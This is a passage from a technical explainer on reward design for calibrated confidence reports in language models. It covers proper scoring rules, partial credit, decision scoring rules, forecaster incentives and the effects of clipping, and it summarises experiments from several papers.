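Training on the even average greatly improved the small model's confidence reports without lowering its accuracy. The small model solved far fewer problems than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which Wu and colleagues simply prompted for its confidence, but its reports better separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 solved 68 percent of the problems, with a similar calibration error of 0.160 and a lower ranking score of 0.706.

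Wu and colleagues found that the logarithmic version, which gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, produced worse rankings than the even average but a larger improvement in the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. These differences may not come from the weighting alone, because they trained the logarithmic version with GRPO and the evenly weighted version with PPO.

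The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure factual questions, training on mathematics with the even average lowered the calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. Wu and colleagues describe this as on par with some frontier models, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.451. But the small model answered only 6 percent of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 means its confidence was still far too high. The critic, which was the best calibrated on BeyondAIME, had an error of 0.665 on SimpleQA.

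Wu and colleagues also asked for a confidence in each step of a solution. Only the final answer had a known outcome, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored that. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence. In their example, ten steps at 0.8 each give a product of 0.11, which is reasonable for a wrong solution even though 0.8 is too high for its steps. If the combined number is the minimum instead, reporting 0.11 requires giving at least one step a confidence of 0.11. Training with the minimum reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.456 to 0.258, while training with the product reduced it to 0.311. Both methods reward honest reporting only of the combined number. Under the minimum, for example, raising the confidence of any step other than the least certain one doesn't change the reward.

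### Where a wrong report is costly

An honest report maximizes expected reward under every average that puts positive weight on all thresholds. These averages differ in how much expected reward a model loses by reporting q instead of p, which Tan and colleagues call the *miscalibration penalty*.

The abstention tests show where the penalty comes from. Suppose p = 0.7 and the model reports 0.9. At thresholds below 0.7 it rightly answers, and at thresholds above 0.9 it rightly abstains. It makes the wrong decision only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and each of these adds

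w(t)·(t − p)/(1 − t)

to the penalty. For a report below p, the thresholds between q and p contribute in the same way, with p − t in place of t − p. Raising w near a decision threshold therefore makes errors there expensive, which has the same effect as the sharply bending curve that Boutilier suggests.

With the running example's weight of 2(1 − t), the factor in front of the distance is 2 at every threshold. This gives the Brier score's penalty of (q − p)², which is the same for a report 0.2 too high as for one 0.2 too low. The Brier-log hybrid has w(t) = 1, which makes it an even average of the original, unscaled tests. Its factor is 1/(1 − t), which rises steeply as t nears 1, so overstating confidence brings a larger penalty than understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues call this an *underconfidence bias*. If the factor falls as t rises, understating confidence brings the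 larger penalty, and the rule has an *overconfidence bias*.

Two families of rules fill the range on either side of the Brier score. In the Overconfidence-k family, the factor is proportional to 1/(1/k + t), and in the Underconfidence-k family it is proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − t). Both families approach the running example as k approaches 0. As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches the plain task reward and Underconfidence-k approaches the Brier-log hybrid. All the rules give a reward of 1 for a right answer at full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer at zero confidence.

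To see whether the biases appear in practice, Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on four datasets, without dividing rewards by the standard deviation. The table shows the reward lost from each of two errors when p = 0.7, followed by average confidence minus accuracy after training on two of the datasets. BigMath contains mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about supplied texts, some of which the experimenters removed. Positive numbers in the last two columns mean overconfidence.

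| Rule | Cost of reporting 0.5 | Cost of reporting 0.9 | BigMath | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Running example | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

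Overconfidence falls sharply over the first three rows, as the theory predicts, but the remaining rows show little pattern. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model with the smallest bias was trained on a rule biased toward overconfidence, and rules biased toward underconfidence still produced overconfident models.

The size of the penalties may matter more than the direction they favour. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average confidence on BigMath was 0.70 above its accuracy. Overconfidence-1000 provides little incentive to correct this, since reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the reward by only 0.004. The rules lower in the table penalise overstatement much more, and most of them brought confidence close to accuracy.

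Other models followed the pattern less closely. Tan and colleagues name one exception, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on the difficult mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, which they attribute to many responses being in an invalid format. The same model also departed from the pattern on HotpotQA-Modified, where its overconfidence fell from 0.38 with the task reward alone to 0.14 with Overconfidence-1, then rose to 0.18 with the Brier-log hybrid.

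### A safe reward that lowered accuracy

The Brier-log hybrid passes all three tests, so a model gains nothing at the optimum by answering badly. On most datasets, training with the hybrid gave accuracy close to that from training with the task reward alone. But on DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 answered only 33 percent of the easy questions correctly after training with the hybrid, compared with 53 percent after training with the task reward alone. The corresponding figures were 23 and 39 percent on the medium questions, and 29 and 42 percent on the hard ones.

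One possible explanation is that the model was overconfident when reinforcement learning began. It answered 16 percent of DeepMath questions correctly, with an average confidence of about 0.93. A wrong answer at that confidence earns −1.73 under the hybrid, twice the loss under the running example, so the model can raise its reward fastest by reporting lower confidence. But when reported confidence is low, the hybrid adds little reward for being right. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one under the task reward alone, 0.20 more under the running example and 0.11 more under the hybrid.

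The other rules fit this explanation. The corresponding gain is 0.33 for Overconfidence-4 and 0.14 for Underconfidence-4, and accuracy on the easy questions falls in the same order, from 53 percent for Overconfidence-4 to 51 for the running example, 49 for Underconfidence-4 and 33 for the hybrid. The experiment does not show that the weak gain caused the drop, and there was no such drop under the hybrid on BigMath, where the model began with 25 percent accuracy and similar overconfidence. A better answer always raises the expected reward under the hybrid, but perhaps by too little for training to find the better answers.

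## Partial credit, many outcomes and reports that guide decisions

Many tasks have results between right and wrong. A program may pass seven of its ten tests, or a grader may give marks for part of a proof. Let the *credit* u be a number from 0 to 1, and let the model report m, the average credit it expects. The obvious way to adapt the running reward is to put u in place of a and m in place of q:

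u − (m − u)²

For a given answer, the squared error is smallest on average when m equals the mean credit μ, so the honest-report condition still holds. The trouble is with the best-effort condition. An honest report has an expected reward of

μ − Var(u),

where the variance Var(u) is the average squared distance between the credit and its mean. The model loses reward whenever its credit is hard to predict.

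A program that is certain to pass half its tests has an expected reward of 0.5. A program that passes all its tests with probability 0.51 and otherwise passes none has a mean score of 0.51 and a variance of 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Subtracting the variance from the mean leaves an expected reward of only 0.26. The second program would need a 71 percent chance of success to match the first.

This problem does not show up under right-or-wrong grading, because the mean then determines the variance and the expected reward is p². With partial credit, two answers can have the same mean and very different variances. Lowering the weight does not help much. Any weight up to 1 is safe for right-or-wrong grading, but with partial credit the answer certain to get half credit has a higher expected reward than the gamble at any weight above 0.04, and at lower weights the same reversal happens between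 answers with closer means.

### A version that ignores the variance

One repair is to treat a credit of u as a fraction u of a right answer and a fraction 1 − u of a wrong one. In the running example, a right answer earns 2m − m² and a wrong one earns −m², so the mixture is

u(2m − m²) + (1 − u)(−m²) = 2mu − m².

The expected reward is 2mμ − m², which no longer depends on the variance and peaks at m = μ, where it equals μ². When u is 0 or 1, u² equals u, so the two rewards are identical. In general, u − (m − u)² exceeds 2mu − m² by u − u². This difference does not depend on the report, so it does not change the incentive to report honestly, but it adds a bonus for partial credit that is largest at half credit, where it equals 0.25.

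The table gives expected rewards under honest reporting.

| Program passes | Mean credit | Variance | u − (m − u)² | 2mu − m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tests for certain | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All with probability 0.51, otherwise none | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 80 or 40 percent, equally likely | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| All with probability 0.7, otherwise none | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

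Only the last column ranks the programs by mean credit. A developer who prefers the reliable program can express that in u, for example by giving 0.7 for passing half the tests.

The same mixing works for every pair of right and wrong rewards that Tan and colleagues characterized, because the expected reward depends on μ in the same way it previously depended on p. For example, the Brier-log hybrid becomes m + (1 − u) ln(1 − m).

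If credits can be negative, a model can earn a high reward for a harmful program. Suppose a program that deletes the user's files gets a credit of −1. A model that expects this credit and reports −1 earns 2 × (−1) × (−1) − 1 = 1, the same as for certain success. To prevent this, the developer can add a constant to every credit so that the lowest is 0, or disallow reports below 0. If reports below 0 are disallowed, a model that expects negative credit does best by reporting 0, which earns 0.

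### Decision scoring rules

The reward 2mu − m² has a longer history in economics. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives it as a rule for paying an expert whose forecasts guide a client's choice, where u is the client's utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer use half of it as their simplest example of a *decision scoring rule* and work out which other rules are possible.

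In their setting, an expert recommends an action to a client and forecasts its outcome. The client, who has a utility for each outcome, follows the recommendation and then pays the expert by a formula fixed in advance. The formula can use only the forecast and the actual outcome, since nobody learns what another action would have led to. The formula is proper if, whatever the expert believes, recommending the best action for the client and forecasting honestly gives the expert the highest expected payment. A language model that writes an answer and forecasts how well the answer will do is in the expert's position, except that it carries out its own recommendation.

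In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of a misapplied Brier score, an expert who receives no task reward prefers a bad but certain outcome to a good but uncertain one. Adding a task reward does not remove this problem. Suppose a software patch can fix a bug fully, partly or not at all, for credits of 1, 0.5 and 0. Patch A has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these outcomes, and patch B is certain to give a partial fix. The model picks a patch and reports the probabilities of all three outcomes. In their version of the Brier score for several outcomes, the expected score of an honest forecast is the sum of its squared probabilities.

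| Patch | Probabilities | Mean credit | Expected score | Credit plus score | Credit plus 0.2 × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45, 0.2, 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

At full weight, the model chooses B over A. Cutting the weight to 0.2 makes it choose A over B, but it still chooses B over C, even though C has a higher mean than B.

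No choice of score avoids this, because a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue roughly as follows. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, but an honest forecast of the first scores higher. A small enough improvement to the second action makes it the better one but still leaves its score lower, so the expert recommends the first. A proper rule must therefore give the same expected score to all honest forecasts with the same expected utility.

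That equality removes the incentive to be accurate about anything else. As with any proper rule, the expected payment for a fixed report is a straight line that never rises above the honest score. Among distributions with the same expected utility, the honest score is flat. A straight line that touches a flat stretch from below, somewhere in its interior, must be flat too. The expert therefore loses nothing by reporting a different distribution with the right expected utility. (The theorem leaves aside actions certain to give the best or worst utility, and false reports that rule out something possible.)

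For the patches, a safe reward therefore cannot distinguish a forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from one of 0.65, 0 and 0.35, because both have a mean of 0.65. Yet a user may care a great deal whether the chance of no fix is 20 or 35 percent. A reward that is strict about all three probabilities will, for some beliefs, favour a worse patch that is easier to predict. With a safe reward, the developer can still ask for the whole distribution, but the model gains nothing by getting more than the mean right.

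The same work by Oesterheld and Conitzer describes two partial solutions. First, a proper rule can strictly reward honest probabilities for facts that the action cannot affect, such as evidence that the client sees before acting. A coding model could earn a full Brier score for its forecast of which operating system the user has. Second, one expert can make a recommendation that the client always follows while another forecasts its outcome. The second expert does not influence the choice, so the client can reward that forecast with an ordinary Brier score.

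They also prove that, for a given report, the payment must be a linear function of the utility obtained, with a slope that is never negative. The reward u − (m − u)² fails because its −u² term makes it nonlinear in u. The slope is the number of shares the expert holds in the project. In the general form of the share-selling picture, the expert therefore buys shares on a price schedule that is the same for every action, and the price never falls as the expert buys more. The last price paid reveals the expected utility.

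The schedule determines how much the client learns. Suppose she gives the expert one share and offers a second for 0.5. The expert buys it only if the expected utility is above 0.5, so the client learns only whether it is above 0.5. With a continuous schedule, she would learn the exact expected utility. The ban on negative reports here amounts to a ban on short-selling, since an expert who owed shares would profit if the project failed.

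### Confidence in several answers at once

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give K different answers to one question, each with its own confidence. The question may have several right answers, such as the diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences.

In the patch example, the probabilities cover the possible results of one action, only one of which occurs. Here each confidence is about whether a particular listed answer is right, and the checker tests every answer. The reward is therefore the same as for playing the right-or-wrong game K times, with a Brier weight of 1/K on each answer. With three answers, one that has probability p of being right contributes an expected (2p + p²)/3 when p is reported honestly, and this rises with p. If the candidate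 answers' probabilities are fixed, the model does best by listing the three most likely answers and reporting their probabilities honestly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem becomes relevant when improving one answer makes another worse. The action is then choosing the whole list, and its expected utility is the expected number of right answers. Suppose the model can concentrate its limited reasoning on one diagnosis, which gives its three answers chances of 0.9, 0 and 0 of being right, or spread the effort and get 0.32 for each. Spreading gives more right answers on average (0.96 compared with 0.9) but a lower expected reward (0.74 compared with 0.87). Because the reward elicits more than the expected number of right answers, it favours lists whose answers are nearly certain to be right or wrong.

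The experiments did not test for that preference. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give three answers on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), short programming tasks (MBPP) and HotpotQA-Modified. On the medical questions, lists from the model trained with the Brier score contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average. Three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence contained 0.65, partly because the samples often repeated a diagnosis. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model. On the programming tasks, the list model did better on both measures. It averaged 1.38 right answers, compared with 0.89 for the single-answer model, and its first answer was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent.

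The next table shows the calibration error (ECE) of the first answer.

| Dataset | One answer, Brier score | Three answers, no score | Three answers, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| MBPP | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Adding the score improved calibration on all three, though a gap of 0.37 on the programming tasks is still very large. The result on HotpotQA-Modified was weak because the model strongly tended to give confidences that added up to 1. Each question has one right answer, and the model's lists contained it less than 30 percent of the time, so honest confidences would usually add up to much less than 1. Lower totals would have earned a higher reward, but Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough during training to find them.

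### Comparing forecasts for several actions

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose depositors read a forecast of a bank run, and the chance of a run is 0.2 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 0.4 is then accurate, with an expected Brier score of −0.24. A forecast of 0 lowers the true chance to 0.2 and has an expected score of −0.20, so the inaccurate forecast does better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, proves that the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes when there are two outcomes, but not when there are more.

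Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response avoids this kind of influence, because each forecast takes the response as given. A client can then compare the forecasts and choose a response. But she can check only the forecast for the response she chooses, so even a forecaster that cares only about its score can steer her towards the response whose outcome is easiest to predict. Keeping a forecaster with a stake in the decision truthful would also require something like Boutilier's compensation rules.

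Hudson recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 analysis of the problem. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The client takes the action with the higher forecast and rewards the forecaster with a log score. Honest forecasts lead the client to take the first action, for an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first action and an honest 0.25 for the second, the client takes the second and the expected score rises to −0.56.

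Othman and Sandholm proved two limits on scoring rules for a client who always takes the action with the best forecast. No scoring rule strictly rewards honest forecasts for every action, because she cannot test the forecasts for actions she does not take. No *symmetric* rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee both that she takes the best action and that the forecast for that action is honest.

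The second limit disappears if the rule can depend on which outcome is good. Chen and Kash describe the rule that Othman and Sandholm found for two outcomes, which is the running reward. The reward is 2q − q² for success and −q² for failure, where q is the forecast for the chosen action. In the example, honest forecasts give an expected reward of 0.5² = 0.25, while steering the client to the second action gives at most 0.25², or about 0.06. The forecaster can still report anything below 0.5 for the second action without affecting its reward.

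Paying several forecasters for improvements brings the problem back. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster believes the chance is 1/3 for solar and agrees with the wind forecast. If the forecaster corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the forecaster earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the forecaster also falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays for the correction. The forecaster's expected gain is then 2/9 under the paper's quadratic score, and it would be 1/9 under the running reward.

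### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash show that a score can make honesty strictly optimal for every action if the client gives each action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The simplest method is to divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If the client picks solar with probability 0.1, she multiplies its score by 10, so the forecast for solar counts as much on average as it would if she always tested it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for all questions if each one might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for proportionally more.

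When there are several forecasters, choosing actions at random keeps them honest only if their scores are also scaled correctly. Chen and Kash give a pair of rules that gives a single expert a strict incentive to be honest. In a market with the same rules, a trader who agrees with the current forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 for two actions does better by replacing both with 0.75, and the client can no longer tell which action is better. The later paper removes this incentive by requiring that a forecast's expected score not depend on how the client chooses.

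The drawback is that the client must sometimes take an action she knows to be bad. She can make this rare, but the score for a rare action must be multiplied by a large number. At a probability of 0.01, a Brier score of −0.81 becomes −81. Hudson adds that people may be unable to commit to a sufficiently bad action, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. These problems don't arise when a developer can try every action, for example by running all the candidate patches in a test environment and scoring every forecast.

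### Asking only for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues also consider a client who asks for one action and a forecast of its outcome, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do, but without assuming that she maximizes expected utility. They prove, with a technical condition at the edges, that a scoring rule can make the expert recommend her favourite action exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent her preferences. This is because an honest expert's expected score is convex, like G, and the expert recommends the action that maximizes it.

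Maximizing expected utility meets this condition. So does preferring a high mean and a low variance, because μ − Var(u) is also a convex function of the probabilities. The reward u − (m − u)² is therefore the right rule for a client who wants the mean minus the variance. A parent with one ticket and two children who would rather toss a coin than name either child has a preference that fails the condition. No scoring rule will reliably recommend the coin toss, because a mixture can never score higher than the better of its two parts.

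If the convex function has no straight stretches, the expert also has a strict incentive to report the full distribution honestly. This does not contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, because with more than two outcomes, many different distributions share the same mean, which gives expected utility straight stretches.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and rewards each one with its own proper score minus the other's. The client takes the action with the most favourable forecast from either. In the earlier example, the actions had success chances of 0.5 and 0.25. If both forecasters know these chances, receive Brier scores and report honestly, each gets a net reward of zero whichever action the client takes, so neither gains by steering her choice.

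- If one forecaster reports 0.2 for the first action, the other's forecast of 0.5 still leads the client to take it, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.3² = 0.09.
- If one reports 0.6 for the second action, the client takes that action, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.35², or about 0.12.
- If both report 0.2 for the first action, the client takes the second, but either forecaster could gain 0.09 by switching to 0.5.

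Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the client takes her preferred action and the forecast for that action is honest. The forecasts can cover any number of outcomes, and the client need not write down a utility function. This zero-sum form is the only symmetric rule that works, apart from extra terms that do not depend on a forecaster's own report. Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong. To get honest forecasts for those too, the client can choose at random among only the actions she finds acceptable.

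Hudson's result seems to go beyond what Oesterheld and Conitzer allow, because it strictly rewards honesty about a full distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer's extension to several experts assumes that each expert might know anything, whatever the others report. Hudson assumes that the forecasters share the same beliefs, so each report can be used to check the other. Two copies of one model may come close to sharing beliefs, but models with different information may not.

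Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn from how their forecasts affected the client's choice. With ordinary scoring, forecasts became more accurate for the actions chosen but less accurate overall, and the client's utility stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, overall accuracy and utility kept rising. Networks that had already learned to steer the client unlearned this faster when they competed against a slightly different forecast from the same network than when their forecasts stopped affecting the choice.

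Zero-sum scoring suits a model that only forecasts. An honest forecaster's expected score is zero no matter how good the chosen action is, so a model that must also choose the action needs a separate reward for choosing well.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses competition to decide which outcomes a forecast should list. In its example, a client choosing between old and new software values four results, from exceeding the target to major failure, at 10, 9, 5 and 0. The old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new one 7.45. Merging the two good results into one category, valued at their average, leaves the old software ahead. Merging the two kinds of failure as well makes the new software look better, at 7.75 to 7.4, so the client makes the wrong choice.

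They show that no score for a single forecaster can reliably produce the simplest adequate list. The shortest list must score highest so that the forecaster will give it when it is adequate. But then the forecaster can give it even when it is inadequate, and the client cannot see what it leaves out. Adding a second forecaster solves this. The first forecaster earns more for a simpler list, and the second can split that list's categories. If the split changes the client's decision, the second gains and the first loses.

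Hudson and colleagues tried the idea on language models that chose unit tests to help a weaker model judge which of two programs was better. Given a plain request, Claude Opus 5 produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity reduced this to fewer than 2 but made the judge less accurate. Prompts that described the competitive rules led to fewer tests and more accurate judgments than the nontechnical prompts did. The researchers also trained eight open models on rewards of this kind. Six proposed fewer tests after training, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one of the eight.

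## Clipping and other nonlinear changes to the reward

Under a proper scoring rule, raising the report q slightly increases the reward if the answer is right and reduces it if the answer is wrong. The average gain equals the average loss when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, which keeps reports honest. If the gain or the loss counts for more than it should, the two balance at a different report. Economists have studied this shift in people, who may value an extra dollar less when they are already winning. Clipping the reward in training, or applying another nonlinear function to it, causes the same shift.

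### The odds formula

Let G be the honest forecaster's expected score, as before. The tangent formulas show that raising q changes the score of a right answer at a rate of (1 − q)G″(q), and that of a wrong answer at a rate of −qG″(q). Suppose changes in reward count with weight w₁ when the answer is right and w₀ when it is wrong. Raising the report then has an average effect of

[p(1 − q)w₁ − (1 − p)qw₀] · G″(q).

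At the best report this is zero, which gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × (w₁/w₀).

Both sides are odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The curvature G″ cancels, so the formula is the same for every smooth, strictly proper rule. With equal weights it gives q = p. In the earlier example, the Brier score counted double for right answers, so w₁/w₀ = 2. Odds of 7/3 then become 14/3, and the best report is again 0.82.

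The weights can depend on the report. The formula then has to hold at the best report, which may take trial and error to find.

### Forecasters with something at stake

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a *utility function* u, which gives the value a person places on a payment. A small change in a payment of x changes that value in proportion to the slope u′(x), so w₁ and w₀ are the slopes at the two possible payments. For a risk-averse person, the slope falls as the payment rises.

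Under the Brier score, someone who reports more than one half gets the larger payment if the event happens. A risk-averse person therefore has a smaller w₁ than w₀ and lowers the report towards one half. Reports below one half rise because the larger payment then comes if the event does not happen. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015), Winkler and Murphy showed this in 1970 for some specific utility functions, and also found that risk-seeking people move their reports away from one half. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2013) shows that all risk-averse people shift their reports towards one half under every smooth proper rule that pays the same for both outcomes at a report of one half.

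Kadane and Winkler (1988) added the problem of a *stake*, which makes the forecaster's wealth depend on the event even without the score, as a farmer's wealth depends on rain. Unlike the kickback to Boutilier's forecaster, which depended on what the mayor did with the forecast, a stake pays the same whatever the report, so a forecaster who maximizes the average payment can ignore it. A risk-averse forecaster who gains from the event has a smaller w₁, and reports a lower probability to collect more from the score if the event doesn't happen.

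The effect can be large. Armantier and Treich illustrate it with the utility function −(2 − x)², whose slope is proportional to 2 − x, and a Brier score with 1 added so that payments run from 0 to 1. For someone who believes the event has a 0.7 chance, the odds formula gives these reports:

| Extra payment if the event happens | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.41 |

The last row is the running reward, a − (q − a)², plus 1. A person with this utility function would therefore report 0.41, while a model trained on the average of the same reward would do best to report 0.7.

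*Hedging* means taking a second action that offsets the risk in the first. Suppose the forecaster can also bet on the event, winning k for each unit bet if it happens and losing the unit otherwise. The forecaster adjusts the bet until a little more would do no good, which means that kpw₁ = (1 − p)w₀. Substituting this into the odds formula gives reported odds of 1/k, or

q = 1/(1 + k).

The report no longer depends on the belief p. At even money (k = 1), everyone who bets some but not all of the available money reports one half, whether they think the event has a 0.5 or a 0.6 chance. Their beliefs affect the size of the bet instead.

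Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, most of them university students. Each person chose one of 149 pairs of payments for each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, whose true probabilities ranged from 3 to 90 percent. The pairs came from a Brier score worth up to 4,000 CFA francs, then about $9. One event, drawn at random, determined what everyone in the session earned.

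In the control group, reports were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, with the switch near one half. Multiplying the payments by ten, which raised the top payment to slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary, increased this bias. People who earned a flat fee and only imagined the payments gave less biased but noisier reports.

One group received a bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happened, and another received 8,000. As predicted, both groups reported lower probabilities, especially for likely events, and the larger bonus had the larger effect. But the reports fell less than the theory predicted. The smaller bonus did not move the crossover to 0.25, and the larger one did not make every report too low.

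Two more groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, at k = 1 or k = 3. Reports became somewhat flatter, though never constant. At k = 3 the crossover was slightly above 0.4, compared with a theoretical value of 0.25. People bet a little on unlikely events and less than the full amount on likely ones.

Describing the same probability in a more complicated way, for example as the sum of the two dice, increased the bias. A person who maximizes expected utility should report the same number either way, so risk aversion doesn't explain all of the bias.

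The usual remedy is to make the payments smaller, but Armantier and Treich show that this can increase the bias for some utility functions. Another is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so someone who maximizes expected utility values every ticket equally. The stake and any bets must also pay out in tickets.

Winkler proposed in 1969 to apply the inverse of the forecaster's utility function to a proper score, so that the utility of the payment equals the score. In Carvalho's example, a forecaster with logarithmic utility is paid an amount equal to the probability they gave to what happened. This linear score makes a risk-neutral forecaster exaggerate, but with logarithmic utility, the utility of the payment is the log score, so the forecaster reports honestly. The designer has to know the utility function, and Carvalho shows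 that even then, people who overweight small probabilities in their decisions will misreport.

### When a model's reward becomes nonlinear

Training that maximizes expected reward is risk-neutral, like a forecaster with a linear utility function. The task reward gives the model a stake of 1 in being right, but an extra unit of reward counts the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so the model has no reason to hedge by misreporting its probability. The fact that people hedge is therefore not a reason to reject a combined reward, provided that training uses the sum unchanged.

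Suppose instead that a developer passes the total through tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is close to 1 near zero and shrinks as the total moves away from zero in either direction. In the running example, a right answer usually has a total further from zero than a wrong one, so w₁ is smaller than w₀. For a model with p = 0.7, the best report falls to about 0.585. Applying tanh only to the score for the report would also distort that score, but adding the task reward afterwards would not distort it further.

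*Clipping* replaces any number outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. A change in the number therefore counts fully inside the range and not at all outside it. The consequences depend on which number the code clips.

### Limiting the reports

The mildest version clips the report q to between ε and 1 − ε, for some small ε, before scoring it. Scores within this range don't change, so a model with p in the range still does best by reporting p. A model with p outside the range does best by reporting the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.01, success chances of 0.99 and 0.995 lead to the same clipped report.

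For the log score, this kind of clipping has a second benefit. The full log score breaks the best-effort condition at any positive weight, because near p = 0 its expected value falls infinitely steeply as p rises, while the expected task reward rises with a slope of only 1. Limiting the reports limits the steepness. At the lower end of the range, an honest model's expected reward has slope

1 − λ ln((1 − ε)/ε),

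and this is the smallest slope anywhere. The condition therefore holds if λ is at most 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 1/203 the limit is 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A larger weight requires a narrower range. At λ = 1, reports would have to stay between about 0.27 and 0.73.

Tan and colleagues propose this clipping for ε = 1/203. They note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill described a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in 1966. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 with the corresponding weight. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

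| Training reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 53 | 63 | 21 |
| Plus log score, λ = 1/ln 202 | 53 | 63 | 21 |
| Plus log score, λ = 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

At the small weight, accuracy stayed at the level reached with the task reward alone. At full weight, the model almost entirely stopped answering the easy DeepMath questions correctly.

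A developer can also allow the model to report only certain numbers. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) asked for whole percentages from 1 to 99, so the log score could not fall below ln 0.01. It gave unreadable responses that same minimum score, so the model could not gain by withholding its forecast.

### Flooring the penalty

A developer who wants to avoid a score of minus infinity might instead limit the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns ln q, but a wrong one earns the higher of ln(1 − q) and ln 0.01. All reports above 0.99 then have the same penalty for a wrong answer, about −4.61, while a right answer still earns more as q rises to 1. In the odds formula, w₀ is zero for these reports but w₁ is not.

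The distortion begins at probabilities below 0.99, because a model can report 1, which is past the point where the penalty stops growing. Reporting 1 has an expected score of (1 − p) ln 0.01, which exceeds the expected score of an honest report once p is above about 0.973. At p = 0.98, an honest report has an expected score of −0.098, while a report of 1 has −0.092.

For any small floor ln ε, the model does best by reporting 1 once its chance of being wrong is below roughly 2.7ε (the factor approaches e as ε shrinks). Lowering the floor from ln 0.01 to ln 0.001 raises the chance of being right at which this happens from 0.973 to about 0.997. The errors are small in absolute terms, but they occur where users might care most. With the floor at ln 0.01, a report of 1 could come from a model that fails once in 40 attempts.

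Ye and colleagues identify this problem in their own work on event forecasting. In one comparison, they used a log score with a floor of 0.001 on the probability given to the actual outcome. The floor caps the penalty, but forecasters can still report lower probabilities. Their counterexample has two outcomes, one with a probability δ below 0.001. If the unlikely outcome happens, the forecaster gets the same score whether they reported δ or 0 for it. Reporting 1 for the likely outcome therefore improves the score if that outcome happens and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Their main training used the Brier score, which needs no floor.

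### *Rewarding Doubt*

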